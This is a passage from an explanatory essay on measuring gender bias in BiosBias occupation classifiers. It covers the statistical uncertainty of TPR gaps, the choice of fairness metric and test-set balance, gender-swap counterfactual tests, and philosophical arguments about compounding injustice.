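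A classifier that counts "she" as evidence against "surgeon" could meet this second condition. If discrimination kept women out of surgery, the word has its weight partly because of that discrimination. Hellman gives the similar example of a lender that uses sex to predict repayment, when women are riskier borrowers only because employers have underpaid them. A lender that uses income instead can compound the same injustice less directly. Similarly, a classifier that misses women because of their specialisms might compound an injustice if someone had steered them away from the specialisms that are easier to recognise.

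Hellman's argument applies only if the imbalance came from injustice, but it doesn't require proof. Hellman holds that people should act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason against an action grows stronger as it becomes more likely that injustice explains the pattern. Past discrimination plausibly explains at least part of the imbalance among surgeons. But some of the imbalance in BiosBias may come from who has a web biography that opens with the wording used to collect the data. Men are 7 per cent of dietitians in the dataset. The RMS gap treats a low TPR for them exactly like a low TPR for women surgeons, but Hellman's argument covers the men only if an injustice explains why they are scarce.

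Compounding also requires that the classifier's output affect people's opportunities. Someone has to use its predictions to decide whom to contact, and the people it misses have to lose something as a result. A classifier used only for research doesn't meet this condition. Even when recruiters use the classifier, a surgeon they can easily find through a professional directory loses little if it misses them.

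Even when both requirements hold, the argument fits women surgeons imperfectly. Hellman is concerned with harm to the person who suffered the original injustice. Women whom discrimination kept out of surgery have no surgeon's biography to misclassify, so the women a classifier misses are those who became surgeons, some of whom may have met few obstacles. Eidelson discusses a similar case, in which a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa to the United States loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. She may have suffered little racial injustice herself, so the decision doesn't amplify an earlier wrong to her. Eidelson still thinks the decision is troubling, because it expresses acceptance of the injustice that made the generalisation true.

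Eidelson's main alternative is that "patterned inequality", in which opportunities follow race or gender, causes harm of its own. If employers use a visible trait to guess at skills, people with that trait have less reason to acquire the skills, and the employers' guess becomes more accurate. This objection would apply even if the pattern had arisen innocently, so it doesn't require showing that injustice caused the imbalance. It also suits the compounding theorem better, because the theorem is about a group's share rather than any individual's history. But it depends more on the consequences, so missing a woman surgeon in a search contributes to the pattern only if it changes who gets work or what people expect of women.

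Other philosophers doubt that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* argues that people can compound an injustice without disrespecting anyone, and that a different duty fully explains what is wrong when they do. It adds that algorithmic decisions rarely violate some versions of the duty not to compound injustice.

The surgeon case has one advantage over Hellman's examples, because objecting to the classifier's mistake doesn't require choosing between accuracy and fairness. Amy really is more likely to die, so a better prediction wouldn't help her, and sparing her the higher price means setting aside accurate information. The classifier, however, is wrong about the woman surgeon. If it made no mistakes, women would still make up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons it found.

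According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it for that group without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others. Scrubbing reduced the gaps with almost no loss of overall accuracy, which suggests that the classifiers with "she" and "he" in their input might fail that criterion. To confirm this, a researcher would have to check that scrubbing raised the TPR for women surgeons, because a gap also shrinks when the classifier gets worse at recognising men.

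## Checking whether the test set or the metric produced the gap

A gap can arise by chance, depending on which people end up in the test set. The test set has only about 34 women rappers, for example, so a classifier that recognises 24 of them has a TPR of 71 per cent, and missing three more would lower it to 62 per cent.

The standard error (SE) measures how much the gap would typically vary between test sets of the same size. With *n*(*g*) people of gender *g* in the occupation:

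SE = √[TPR(woman) × (1 − TPR(woman)) / *n*(woman) + TPR(man) × (1 − TPR(man)) / *n*(man)]

The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. About 95 per cent of such intervals contain the true gap, meaning the one that an unlimited supply of similar biographies would show. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) treats this kind of large-sample interval as the traditional approach to TPR gaps. The counts from Eshuijs and colleagues give these margins if the TPR is 70 per cent for both genders:

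| Occupation | Women in test set | Men in test set | Margin on the gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Professor | 13,323 | 16,205 | ±1 point |
| Surgeon | 493 | 2,825 | ±4 points |
| Nurse | 4,309 | 434 | ±5 points |
| Dietitian | 922 | 72 | ±11 points |
| DJ | 53 | 319 | ±13 points |
| Rapper | 34 | 318 | ±16 points |

The margin of error depends mostly on the number of biographies from the rarer gender, so the most gendered occupations tend to have the least certain gaps. A 10-point gap among rappers could easily be chance, but the gap of minus 16.5 points that De-Arteaga and colleagues found among surgeons is unlikely to be, since its interval runs from about minus 21 to minus 12 points. Even if no occupation had a true gap, one or two of 28 such intervals would probably exclude zero.

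The formula is unreliable when the classifier recognises very few people in a group or misses very few. If it recognised 31 of the 34 women rappers, the interval would depend on just three misses. One alternative is the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets at random from the existing one, allowing repeats, and measures how much the result varies. But *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) found that in small groups the bootstrap tends to give intervals that are off-centre and too narrow. When any count is in single digits, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends a Bayesian interval, which starts from a range of possible rates and updates it with the counts.

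All these intervals treat the trained classifier as fixed, as *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems, states explicitly. For a group with 42 people in the test set, it reports a TPR of 67 per cent with an interval from 44 to 88. Retraining the classifier would add further variation, and many BiosBias papers report only the variation from retraining. Eshuijs and colleagues, for instance, give an RMS gap of 16.4 points plus or minus 0.5. The 0.5 is the spread over five training runs and doesn't measure how the result would change with different people in the test set.

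### Why the RMS gap is above zero for a fair classifier

Chance makes some measured gaps too high and others too low. The RMS gap squares them all, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. For each occupation:

average measured gap² = true gap² + SE²

If every true gap were zero, the RMS gap would still be about the square root of the average squared standard error. With the dataset's counts and a TPR of 70 per cent for both genders in every occupation, that is 3.8 points. Six occupations in which one gender has fewer than 300 biographies (rapper, DJ, yoga teacher, paralegal, interior designer and dietitian) contribute 63 per cent of the average squared standard error.

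Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of differences between groups are too high for this reason. Their remedy for one such summary, the variance, is to subtract the average squared standard error, and to report zero if the result is negative. The same algebra works for the RMS gap:

corrected RMS gap = √[(1/28) × Σ (Gap(*y*)² − SE(*y*)²)]

The correction hardly affects large gaps. It lowers the 16.4-point gap that Eshuijs and colleagues measured for a standard classifier to about 16.0. It matters more for the 7.1-point gap they measured after reweighting the training data, which becomes about 6.0. Noise therefore makes the improvement look smaller than it is, and makes it hard to rank methods whose RMS gaps differ by only a point or so.

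Smaller test sets add more noise to the RMS gap. With 10,000 test biographies in the same proportions, a classifier with no true gaps would have an RMS gap of about 12 points. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* reports 28.5 points on a reduced copy of BiosBias, and how much of that is noise depends on how many people the copy has in the rarest groups.

A simple bootstrap doesn't remove the excess. The measured gaps already contain chance variation, and resampling adds the same amount again, so the resampled RMS gaps of a classifier with no true gaps would centre on about 5.4 points instead of 3.8. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 equal groups with the same true performance, so the true variance between groups was zero. None of their 1,000 ordinary bootstrap intervals contained zero, and neither did any interval when they subtracted the sampling error once from each resample.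 When they subtracted it roughly twice, to cover the original sampling and the resampling, 99.7 per cent of the intervals contained zero.

They also tried this on census data, using a model that predicted who earned over $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the TPR differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals for those differences included zero.

Shuffling gender labels is a simpler way to test whether there is any gap. A researcher keeps each biography's occupation and prediction but randomly reassigns the "female" and "male" labels within each occupation. Of the 4,743 nurses in the test set, a random 4,309 would be labeled "female", the same number as before. The researcher then calculates the RMS gap and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. If hardly any of the shuffled RMS gaps are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The shuffled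 results also show how large an RMS gap noise alone would produce.

A permutation test should shuffle gender labels within each occupation, because shuffling them across occupations can produce too many false alarms. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) simulated a fair classifier and two groups of 200 people. The correct answer was "yes" for 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, much as nursing is far more common among women than men in BiosBias. Shuffling everybody together gave a false alarm in 12.2 per cent of trials, instead of the intended 5 per cent, and a basic bootstrap did so in 10.8 per cent. Dividing each difference by its standard error lowered the rate to 4.9 per cent. Within one occupation, the test compares two simple proportions, for which DiCiccio and colleagues consider ordinary shuffling valid.

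A statistically significant gap is not necessarily important. With nearly 30,000 professors in the test set, even a 2-point gap would be significant.

The RMS gap can also be misleadingly low when a classifier never predicts an occupation, because its TPR for that occupation is then zero for both genders, and so is the gap. Two of the methods that Eshuijs and colleagues tried failed to recognise two rare occupations. The RMS gap also depends on which occupations are included. The standard classifier's was 16.4 points on all 28 occupations but 8.3 on the eight with the most women and men. Correcting for noise only lowers these to about 16.0 and 8.2, so most of the difference presumably comes from leaving out strongly gendered occupations such as nurse and surgeon.

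### Repeating the experiment 200 times

In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of collecting different training data, which formulas for sampling error don't cover. They drew 50 random samples of each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies), trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 70 per cent of each sample, and tested it on the rest. Every sample had the same proportion of women and men in each occupation as the full dataset.

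Most TPR gaps favoured men among surgeons and women among physicians. But some samples of 10,000 or 20,000 biographies gave the opposite result, so a researcher with one such sample could have reported that the classifier favoured women surgeons. The average gap also changed with the sample size.

Sample size explains much of this. A sample of 10,000 biographies has 51 women surgeons, and only about 15 of them are in the test set. If the true positive rates for women and men are both around 60 per cent, the margin of error on the gap is about 27 points. With 120,000 biographies, the test set has about 185 women surgeons and the margin falls to about 8 points. The smallest samples also produced classifiers that were poor at identifying surgeons. They predicted "surgeon" only 41 times in the test set, compared with 903 times for the largest sample.

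For small samples, Jourdan and colleagues recommend group parity, which compares how often the classifier predicts "surgeon" for women and for men, whatever their real jobs. It varied much less than the TPR gap, but it also reflects how many women and men really are surgeons. About 1.1 per cent of the women in BiosBias and 5.3 per cent of the men are surgeons, so even a flawless classifier would have a group parity gap of about minus 4 points. Measuring that gap reliably therefore does little to show whether the classifier misses female surgeons more often than male ones. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that a metric has to be chosen for what it measures as well as for its stability.

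In the large samples, the classifier unexpectedly favoured women among physicians on all three metrics, even though about half of physicians are women. This fits the earlier example, in which physicians had a gap in women's favour because the similar occupation of surgeon is mostly male.

### Other ways to compare women and men

A classifier can look fair on one metric and unfair on another because each compares different people. The main alternatives to the TPR are:

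| Metric or criterion | What it compares between women and men |
|---|---|
| Precision | Of the people the classifier calls nurses, the fraction who are nurses |
| False positive rate | Of the people who are not nurses, the fraction the classifier calls nurses |
| Independence | How often the classifier predicts each occupation, whatever people's real jobs |
| Separation | How often it predicts each occupation among people with the same real job |
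| Sufficiency | How common each real job is among people with the same predicted occupation |

Independence is demographic parity extended to 28 occupations, and separation is equalized odds. Group parity is the independence comparison for a single occupation, and equal precision is also called predictive parity.

A flawless classifier satisfies separation and sufficiency, but it fails independence whenever the mix of occupations differs between women and men. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* measures independence by the fraction of one gender's predictions that would have to change to match the other's mix of occupations. By the dataset's counts, a flawless classifier would score about 23 per cent. SmolLM2-1.7B, one of the language models in that study, scored 13.3 per cent, which is fairer by this measure, even though it predicted the right occupation for only 28.7 per cent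 of people.

A large gap in independence can still come partly from the classifier. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) reports a classifier that predicted "professor" for 86 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women. The paper attributes this gap to the gendered mix of occupations, not to the model. But in the full dataset, 31 per cent of men and 29 per cent of women are professors, so the explanation works only if the experiment used a very different selection of occupations.

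A change can also shrink the gap on one metric and widen it on another. Jourdan and colleagues replaced every first name with "Camille" and used the same gender's pronouns and titles in all the biographies. The classifier then predicted "surgeon" for more women, so it recognised more of the women surgeons and the TPR gap shrank. But more of the women it called surgeons were not surgeons, so the precision gap grew. This would be an improvement for a recruiter worried about overlooking women surgeons, but perhaps not for one who wanted few wrong names on a shortlist.

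### The same classifier on three test sets

The composition of the test set can reverse the result even when the metric and classifier stay the same. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov trained a RoBERTa model on the original training data and scored it on three test sets. One had the original proportions. They balanced the other two so that each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, one by repeating biographies of the less common gender (oversampling) and the other by discarding biographies of the more common gender (subsampling).

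| Measure | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TPR gap correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sum of TPR gaps | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| False positive rate gap correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Precision gap correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Sum of precision gaps | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

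The correlations relate each occupation's gap to its share of women in the training data. The sums add the absolute values of the gaps, so 2.35 means an average TPR gap of about 8 percentage points. For independence, separation and sufficiency, a higher score means a larger departure from the criterion.

The TPR results barely changed, as expected from the definition. The TPR for women nurses is calculated only from women nurses, so adding or removing men cannot affect it. Discarding some of the women changes it only by chance.

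Precision depends on how many real nurses there are relative to the people whom the classifier mistakes for nurses. An example with invented rates shows how its gap can change sign. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 per cent of women nurses and 75 per cent of men nurses. It also mistakes 6 per cent of women physicians and 2 per cent of men physicians for nurses, and makes no other mistakes of this kind. In a test set with the original proportions, and in one balanced by subsampling, the results would be:

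| | Women, original | Men, original | Women, balanced | Men, balanced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nurses | 4,309 | 434 | 434 | 434 |
| Nurses recognised | 3,878 | 326 | 391 | 326 |
| Physicians called nurses | 294 | 95 | 285 | 95 |
| Precision | 93% | 77% | 58% | 77% |

The classifier labels women as nurses too readily. This lowers precision only slightly in the original test set, because there are so many female nurses that the label is usually right. Subsampling removes nine tenths of them but almost none of the female physicians, so mistakes make up a much larger fraction of the women labelled as nurses. The precision gap goes from plus 16 points to minus 20, although the classifier and all its error rates stay the same. Oversampling reverses the gap less, to about minus 4 points, because it adds male nurses and leaves the women's precision almost unchanged.

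Orgad and Belinkov give essentially this explanation. In men's occupations the pattern is reversed, so the correlation is positive in the original test set and negative in the balanced ones.

Independence improves in the balanced test sets because women and men then have the same mix of jobs. The fall in the separation score is harder to explain, since separation compares people with the same real job. Orgad and Belinkov compare each gender's predictions with the combined predictions for both genders, which change when the test set is balanced. But when the differences are small, this change should reduce the score by at most half, and the score fell by about 90 per cent when they oversampled. Their measure may also be sensitive to predictions that are rare or absent in small groups.

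The result for sufficiency depends heavily on how the test set is balanced. A researcher who oversampled would report that the original test set exaggerated the sufficiency gap, while one who subsampled would report that it hid most of the gap. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) examined yes-or-no classifiers in general and also found that imbalanced data can noticeably change how group fairness measures behave.

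### Balanced or original proportions

Orgad and Belinkov recommend balancing the test set, arguing that researchers should measure a model's bias on data that is as unbiased as possible. This makes sense for comparing classifiers, especially by independence or precision. When each occupation has equal numbers of women and men, a difference in how often the classifier predicts "nurse" for women and for men can no longer come from differences in their actual jobs.

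Keeping the original proportions of men and women makes most sense when someone wants to forecast what a classifier would do in use. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6 per cent of those the classifier recognised. In a balanced test set, the same TPRs would make women 50 per cent of the surgeons and 43 per cent of those recognised. Because far fewer than half of surgeons are women, those figures would be of little help to a recruiter who wanted to know how many women a search would find. A recruiter deciding how far to trust the label "nurse" on a man's profile also needs the label's precision among the people being searched.

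Balancing the test set by subsampling within occupations discards about a quarter of the biographies and raises the RMS gap that noise alone would produce from 3.8 to 4.9 points. Oversampling keeps every biography, but it repeats those of the 34 women rappers about nine times each to match the 318 men. A researcher who treated the copies as different people would calculate a margin of error of 7 points on the rapper gap instead of 16.

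There is little reason to balance the test set when measuring the TPR gap, because the gap doesn't depend on the gender proportions and balancing only makes the measurement noisier or its error harder to calculate. For precision, independence and sufficiency, the right proportions depend on what the measurement is for. The original proportions aren't necessarily realistic, since they reflect who has a suitable web biography rather than who works in each occupation.

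Researchers could avoid most of this choice by publishing two tables, one for women and one for men, showing how many people in each occupation received each prediction. Anyone could then calculate all the metrics for the original proportions, for balanced ones, or for the workforce a particular recruiter deals with. The calculation assumes that biographies within each occupation would stay much the same if the proportions changed.

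### What to report with a gap

Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias in language technology. All but two used three or fewer metrics of how gender affects a model's results on a task, and the papers typically did not explain their choice. Orgad and Belinkov advise researchers to justify a metric by the harm it measures, or else to use many. Using many makes it easier to find one that gives the desired answer, so it would help to choose the main metric before running the test.

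A reader needs the following to interpret a gap on BiosBias:

- The copy of the dataset, its size, and any occupations or people left out. Jourdan and colleagues used a copy with 388,862 biographies and 2,002 women surgeons, whereas Eshuijs and colleagues had more biographies but only 1,972 women surgeons.
- Whether the text included explicit gender cues, and the exact rule for removing or replacing them.
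- The number of women and men in each occupation in the test set, and whether the researcher balanced it by repeating or discarding biographies.
- A confidence interval for each gap, a correction for noise in the RMS gap, and the spread over several training runs, with the two kinds of uncertainty kept apart. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) gives bootstrap standard errors for one fairness measure on BiosBias, but the same table lists accuracy gaps of 2.84 and 2.54 points without any, so it is hard to tell whether they really differ.
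- The metric and the reason for choosing it, along with the TPRs themselves, since a gap of zero can mean that the classifier never recognised anyone.

In the 2019 experiment, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 54.5 per cent of roughly 490 women surgeons and 71 per cent of roughly 2,800 men. The gap in true positive rate (TPR), women's rate minus men's, was minus 16.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about minus 21 to minus 12. This result came from the original dataset of 397,340 biographies, with explicit gender cues left in and the test set unbalanced. The researchers chose the TPR because it let them study how a classifier could compound existing gender imbalances.

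## Testing whether the classifier uses gender

A gap of 16.5 points among surgeons doesn't show whether the classifier relied on words like "she" and "he". One way to find out is to change those words and run the classifier again. Nancy Lee's biography would then say that "he" graduated from Lehigh University, but the degree, date and clinical experience would stay the same. If the prediction changes from "nurse" to "physician", the edit must have caused the change.

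A gender swap changes the words that indicate gender in a biography, to see whether the classifier's prediction changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare it to an experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with invented résumés and varied only the names, to measure how an applicant's apparent gender and race affected the chance of an interview. A classifier is easier to test than an employer, because a researcher can run it on both versions of every biography.

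The swap also works better for occupations than for some other tasks, because changing "she" to "he" doesn't change whether Nancy Lee is a nurse. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied programs that detect toxic comments. One rated "Some people are gay" 98 per cent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2 per cent. Garg and colleagues warn that some swaps change the correct answer in this task, because people use "gay" as an insult but not "straight".

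### Changing the words or changing the person

A swap shows what the classifier would predict if the same biography had the other gender's cues. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish this from what it would predict if the person had been the other gender. A male Nancy Lee might have chosen a different specialism, described his work differently or never become a nurse. To find out what the classifier would predict for him, a researcher would have to change everything in the biography that depends on gender.

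Nobody knows what all those changes would be. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) illustrates the problem with Bob, an imaginary Black defendant. A court wants to know how likely he is to reoffend, and whether the answer would differ if he were white. Bob could have had white parents, or his parents could have had white parents. He might have grown up in the same mostly Black neighbourhood or somewhere else. Each version gives him a different life and probably a different criminal record.

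Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, suggest studying the effect of a stand-in for gender, such as a name, because a name is something that people can actually change. Even then, it matters when the change happens. A simplified version of their model shows why:

score = *a* × cue + *b* × rest of the text

rest of the text = *c* × cue + other influences

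Changing the cue by one unit in a finished biography changes the score by *a*, but changing it before the biography is written changes the score by *a* + *bc*, because the wording changes too. The German résumé experiment by Leininger and colleagues found an effect that included wording, since language models used slightly different words for women's names. A gender swap measures only *a*, so it would miss bias that enters through the wording and could find a large effect even where *a* and *bc* cancel out.

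### What changed in 2019

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the three classifiers they had trained with explicit gender cues. They swapped pronouns and titles in the test biographies, deleted first names, and counted how many predictions changed.

| Text representation | Predictions that changed | Approximate number of biographies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bag-of-words | 5.5% | 5,500 |
| Averaged word vectors | 12.2% | 12,100 |
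| Recurrent network | 4.6% | 4,600 |

All three classifiers therefore use the cues. But the percentages don't show how many people the cues harm, because they count every changed prediction, including those that went from wrong to right or from one wrong occupation to another. They also combine two edits, so they don't show how often deleting a name like "Nancy" would change a prediction if "she" stayed in place. A run with only the names deleted would have measured that.

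The number of changed predictions is also a poor guide to the pattern of TPR gaps. The classifier with averaged word vectors changed more than twice as many predictions as either of the others, but its gap correlation was almost the same as theirs.

To find out which mistakes the cues cause, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for people whom the bag-of-words classifier got wrong with the original cues and right after the swap. These were the most common mistakes for each gender:

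| True occupation | Prediction with the original cues | Percentage |
|---|---|---:|
| Women rappers | Model | 14.7% |
| Women pastors | Teacher | 8.5% |
| Women software engineers | Professor | 6.5% |
| Women surgeons | Professor | 4.8% |
| Women surgeons | Physician | 3.8% |
| Men paralegals | Attorney | 7.1% |
| Men interior designers | Architect | 4.7% |
| Men dietitians | Professor | 4.3% |
| Men interior designers | Photographer | 3.5% |
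| Men yoga teachers | Teacher | 3.3% |

In all ten cases, the subject's gender is more common in the occupation the classifier wrongly predicted than in the correct one. A classifier that had learned the gender ratio in each occupation would make mistakes like these.

It is less clear what these are percentages of. De-Arteaga and colleagues define the denominator as the people in the occupation whom the classifier gets right only after the swap. By that definition, 14.7 per cent of the women rappers whom it classified correctly only with men's cues had previously been classified as models. But the classifier first gave everyone in that group one of 27 wrong occupations, so the percentages for each true occupation would have to add up to 100. For men paralegals, "attorney" accounts for 7.1 per cent. Each of the other 26 wrong occupations accounts for at most 3.3 per cent, since a higher percentage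 would have made the list, so the total is at most 92.9 per cent.

The denominator is probably everyone of that gender in the occupation. The test set has about 34 women rappers, and five out of 34 is 14.7 per cent. No group smaller than 34 would give that percentage. So the most striking result in the table is probably based on five people, and with four it would have been 11.8 per cent.

The surgeon figures are more reliable, because the test set has about 490 women surgeons. If the denominator is all of these women, the classifier mistook about 19 for physicians and 24 for professors, but recognised all 43 as surgeons when their biographies had men's cues. Recognising them would raise the women's TPR from 54.5 to about 63 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for men, so the cues would explain roughly half of the gap. This estimate leaves out women whom the classifier mistook for something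 else, such as nurses, and any whom it stopped recognising after the swap.

### Other ways to swap gender

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, repeated the analysis without editing any words. They used the language model BERT to turn each biography into a list of numbers, then replaced the part of the list that reveals gender to a simple classifier with an estimate of what it would be for the other gender. They again found eight of the ten mistakes from 2019, but not women rappers being classified as models or women software engineers as professors.

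Their percentages are higher (for example, 10.8 per cent for women surgeons called physicians), partly because they divide by the number of people whom the classifier gets right after the edit. Their method may also exaggerate the effect of gender. They tested it on artificial sentences in which gender was strongly correlated with the correct answer, as it is in BiosBias. Swapping the actual words shifted the predicted probabilities by 0.225 on average, but their method estimated 0.280.

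*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) also examined how a classifier trained on BiosBias chooses between two occupations. Gender had by far its largest effect on the choice between paralegal and attorney, with "male" favouring attorney. This matches the most common misclassification of men in 2019.

Swapping names allows a finer comparison, because some names are more strongly associated with one gender than others. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) took 135 biographies of women and 135 of men from each occupation and removed names and pronouns. They inserted each of 470 first names into every biography and asked four language models for the occupation, which took about 3.6 million prompts per model. Every name appeared in the same texts, so differences in people's careers could not affect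 the comparison.

Llama 3.1 recognised pastors less often when their names were more feminine (a correlation of −0.55), and dietitians more often (0.68). For one pastor, who had written devotional books for sports fans, the model answered "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan, and "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Khadijah. The correlations show that the effect is consistent, but not how large it is.

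Some of the edited biographies were contradictory. The model classified one dietitian as a personal trainer when the name was Hunter and as a dietitian when it was Bonnie, but both versions mentioned pregnancy and "becoming a new mom". Contradictory biographies like this are unlike most of the text a model learns from, so the model's predictions for them may be a poor guide to how it classifies real men.

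### Comparing the swap with the TPR gap

A swap can produce a gap for each occupation, just as a comparison of women and men does. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, measured both on the same classifiers. For the swap gap, they gave everyone in an occupation women's cues, then gave everyone men's cues, and compared the results:

swap gap(*y*) = TPR(everyone in *y*, women's cues) − TPR(everyone in *y*, men's cues)

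A negative swap gap means that women's cues make the occupation harder to recognise. Both rates come from the same people, so differences between women's and men's careers or writing styles cannot produce a swap gap on their own.

Chen and colleagues trained BERT and a related model, ALBERT, to predict occupations. They kept the first sentence of each biography, with the job title blanked out, so the models had more information than in most BiosBias studies.

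| Model | Overall accuracy | RMS TPR gap | RMS swap gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 95.6% | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| ALBERT | 95.5% | 7.9 points | 2.6 points |

The swap gap was closer to zero than the TPR gap in nearly every occupation. The pronouns and titles therefore seem to explain only a small part of the difference in accuracy between women and men.

However, the swap gap probably understates how much these models use gender cues. Chen and colleagues list swaps for pronouns and titles but not for first names. "Nancy" would stay in a biography that now said "he", so a model could still rely on the name.

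The swap gap can also be small because effects in opposite directions cancel:

swap gap(*y*) = (number recognised only with women's cues − number recognised only with men's cues) / number in the occupation

Suppose the classifier recognises 10 of 100 DJs only with women's cues and another 10 only with men's. The swap gap is zero, even though the cues change the result for 20 DJs. Garg and colleagues avoided this by averaging the size of each change, regardless of direction. Chen and colleagues kept the direction because they wanted to know which gender the classifier favoured. A researcher could report both measures.

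### When the two gaps disagree

In some occupations, the swap gap and the TPR gap had opposite signs. DJ and pastor were examples in one of the language models. Chen and colleagues also trained a bag-of-words classifier, and give its figures for the occupations where this happened, including:

| Occupation | TPR gap | Swap gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| DJ | −11.5 points | +0.8 points |
| Pastor | +1.3 points | −8.8 points |
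| Physician | +10.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Architect | +0.2 points | −3.0 points |

The disagreement about DJs may be due to chance. The test set has about 372 DJs, so a swap gap of 0.8 points is a difference of three people. The TPR gap is uncertain too, because only about 53 of those DJs are women.

The result for pastors is harder to dismiss. Even the smallest occupation has about 350 test biographies, so a swap gap of −8.8 points means that at least 30 more pastors were recognisable only with men's cues than only with women's. Yet the classifier recognised women pastors slightly more often than men. Splitting the TPR gap into two parts shows how this can happen:

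TPR gap = [TPR(women's texts, women's cues) − TPR(women's texts, men's cues)] + [TPR(women's texts, men's cues) − TPR(men's texts, men's cues)]

The first bracket is the effect of the cues on women, and the second is the effect of everything else that differs between women's and men's biographies, including any names left in. If the swap affects women and men pastors equally, the first bracket is −8.8 points and the second must be about +10.1. Women pastors' biographies would then contain clearer evidence of their occupation than men's, which would more than offset the penalty for "she". *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes a finer split into direct, indirect and spurious effects of gender, but calculating it requires assumptions about how gender affects everything else in the data.

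According to the earlier explanation of how base rates can produce a gap, physicians should have a positive swap gap, but theirs is slightly negative. "She" may make the classifier less likely to mistake a physician for a surgeon but more likely to mistake one for a nurse, and the two effects could cancel out. Whatever the reason, the pronouns and titles don't explain why this classifier recognises female physicians 10.5 points more often than male ones.

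### Setting the weights of gender words to zero

A bag-of-words classifier has a separate weight for each word, which allows a more direct test. Chen and colleagues multiplied the weights of all the gender words by a factor *w*. With *w* = 1 the classifier is unchanged, and with *w* = 0 it ignores those words. Larger values of *w* generally made both gaps larger, and negative values reversed the bias.

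With *w* = 0, the swap gap was necessarily zero in every occupation, because the original and swapped biographies differ only in words that no longer affect the predictions. More informatively, most occupations still had a TPR gap.

The classifier can still use gender despite the zero swap gaps, because it can give weight to "husband" or other gendered words that the swap doesn't change. Garg and colleagues make the same point about replacing every identity word with a single neutral marker. This guarantees a perfect result on the swap test, but the classifier may still discriminate by using other words.

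The remaining TPR gaps do not show that the classifier does use gender either, because they could come from differences in specialism. Group statistics alone cannot determine whether it does. Hardt and colleagues showed this with their example of two lenders, and Kilbertus and colleagues restate it in terms of cause and effect.

A researcher could extend the swap to more words, changing "husband" to "wife" and "actress" to "actor". But words like "midwife" are evidence of both gender and occupation, so no replacement for them would change only the evidence of gender.

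Whether an effect that runs through someone's specialism counts as discrimination is also partly a moral question. Kilbertus and colleagues discuss the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better. Someone who considers the choice of department an acceptable influence will see no discrimination in the overall difference, but someone who thinks women were steered towards those departments may disagree. People could disagree in the same way about a surgeon's specialism, and more swaps would not settle the disagreement.

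In special cases, comparing groups does show whether a classifier's predictions would change if people's gender were different. Anthis and Veitch show that equalized odds is equivalent to the predictions staying the same if gender and the label are linked only because both affect who enters the dataset. For BiosBias, that would mean gender doesn't influence which occupation people take up, which is hard to believe.

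### Attention to the word "women"

Scrubbed biographies contain no pronouns or titles to swap, so De-Arteaga and colleagues used a different method to study what the classifier does without those words. They compared the attention weights of two versions of the recurrent network, one trained and tested with explicit gender cues and the other without.

De-Arteaga and colleagues focused on words that had helped a separate network guess gender from scrubbed text, such as "women" and "husband". In every occupation, the network without explicit gender cues gave "women" more attention than the network with them did. The increase was smaller for "husband" and "wife". The researchers conclude that the network without the cues probably uses such words as substitutes. It gave attention to "women" even in occupations with little or no TPR gap, so they also conclude that using gender information doesn't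 necessarily produce a gap. The results for pastors also suggest this.

Part of the increase may arise because the attention weights in a biography add up to 1, so deleting some words leaves more for the rest. Suppose that "she", "her" and the first name receive 40 per cent of the attention and "women" receives 3 per cent. If deleting the first three spreads their 40 per cent over the remaining words in proportion to their existing weights, "women" rises to 5 per cent but is no more important relative to the other remaining words. Checking whether neutral words gained by the same proportion would have helped to rule this out.

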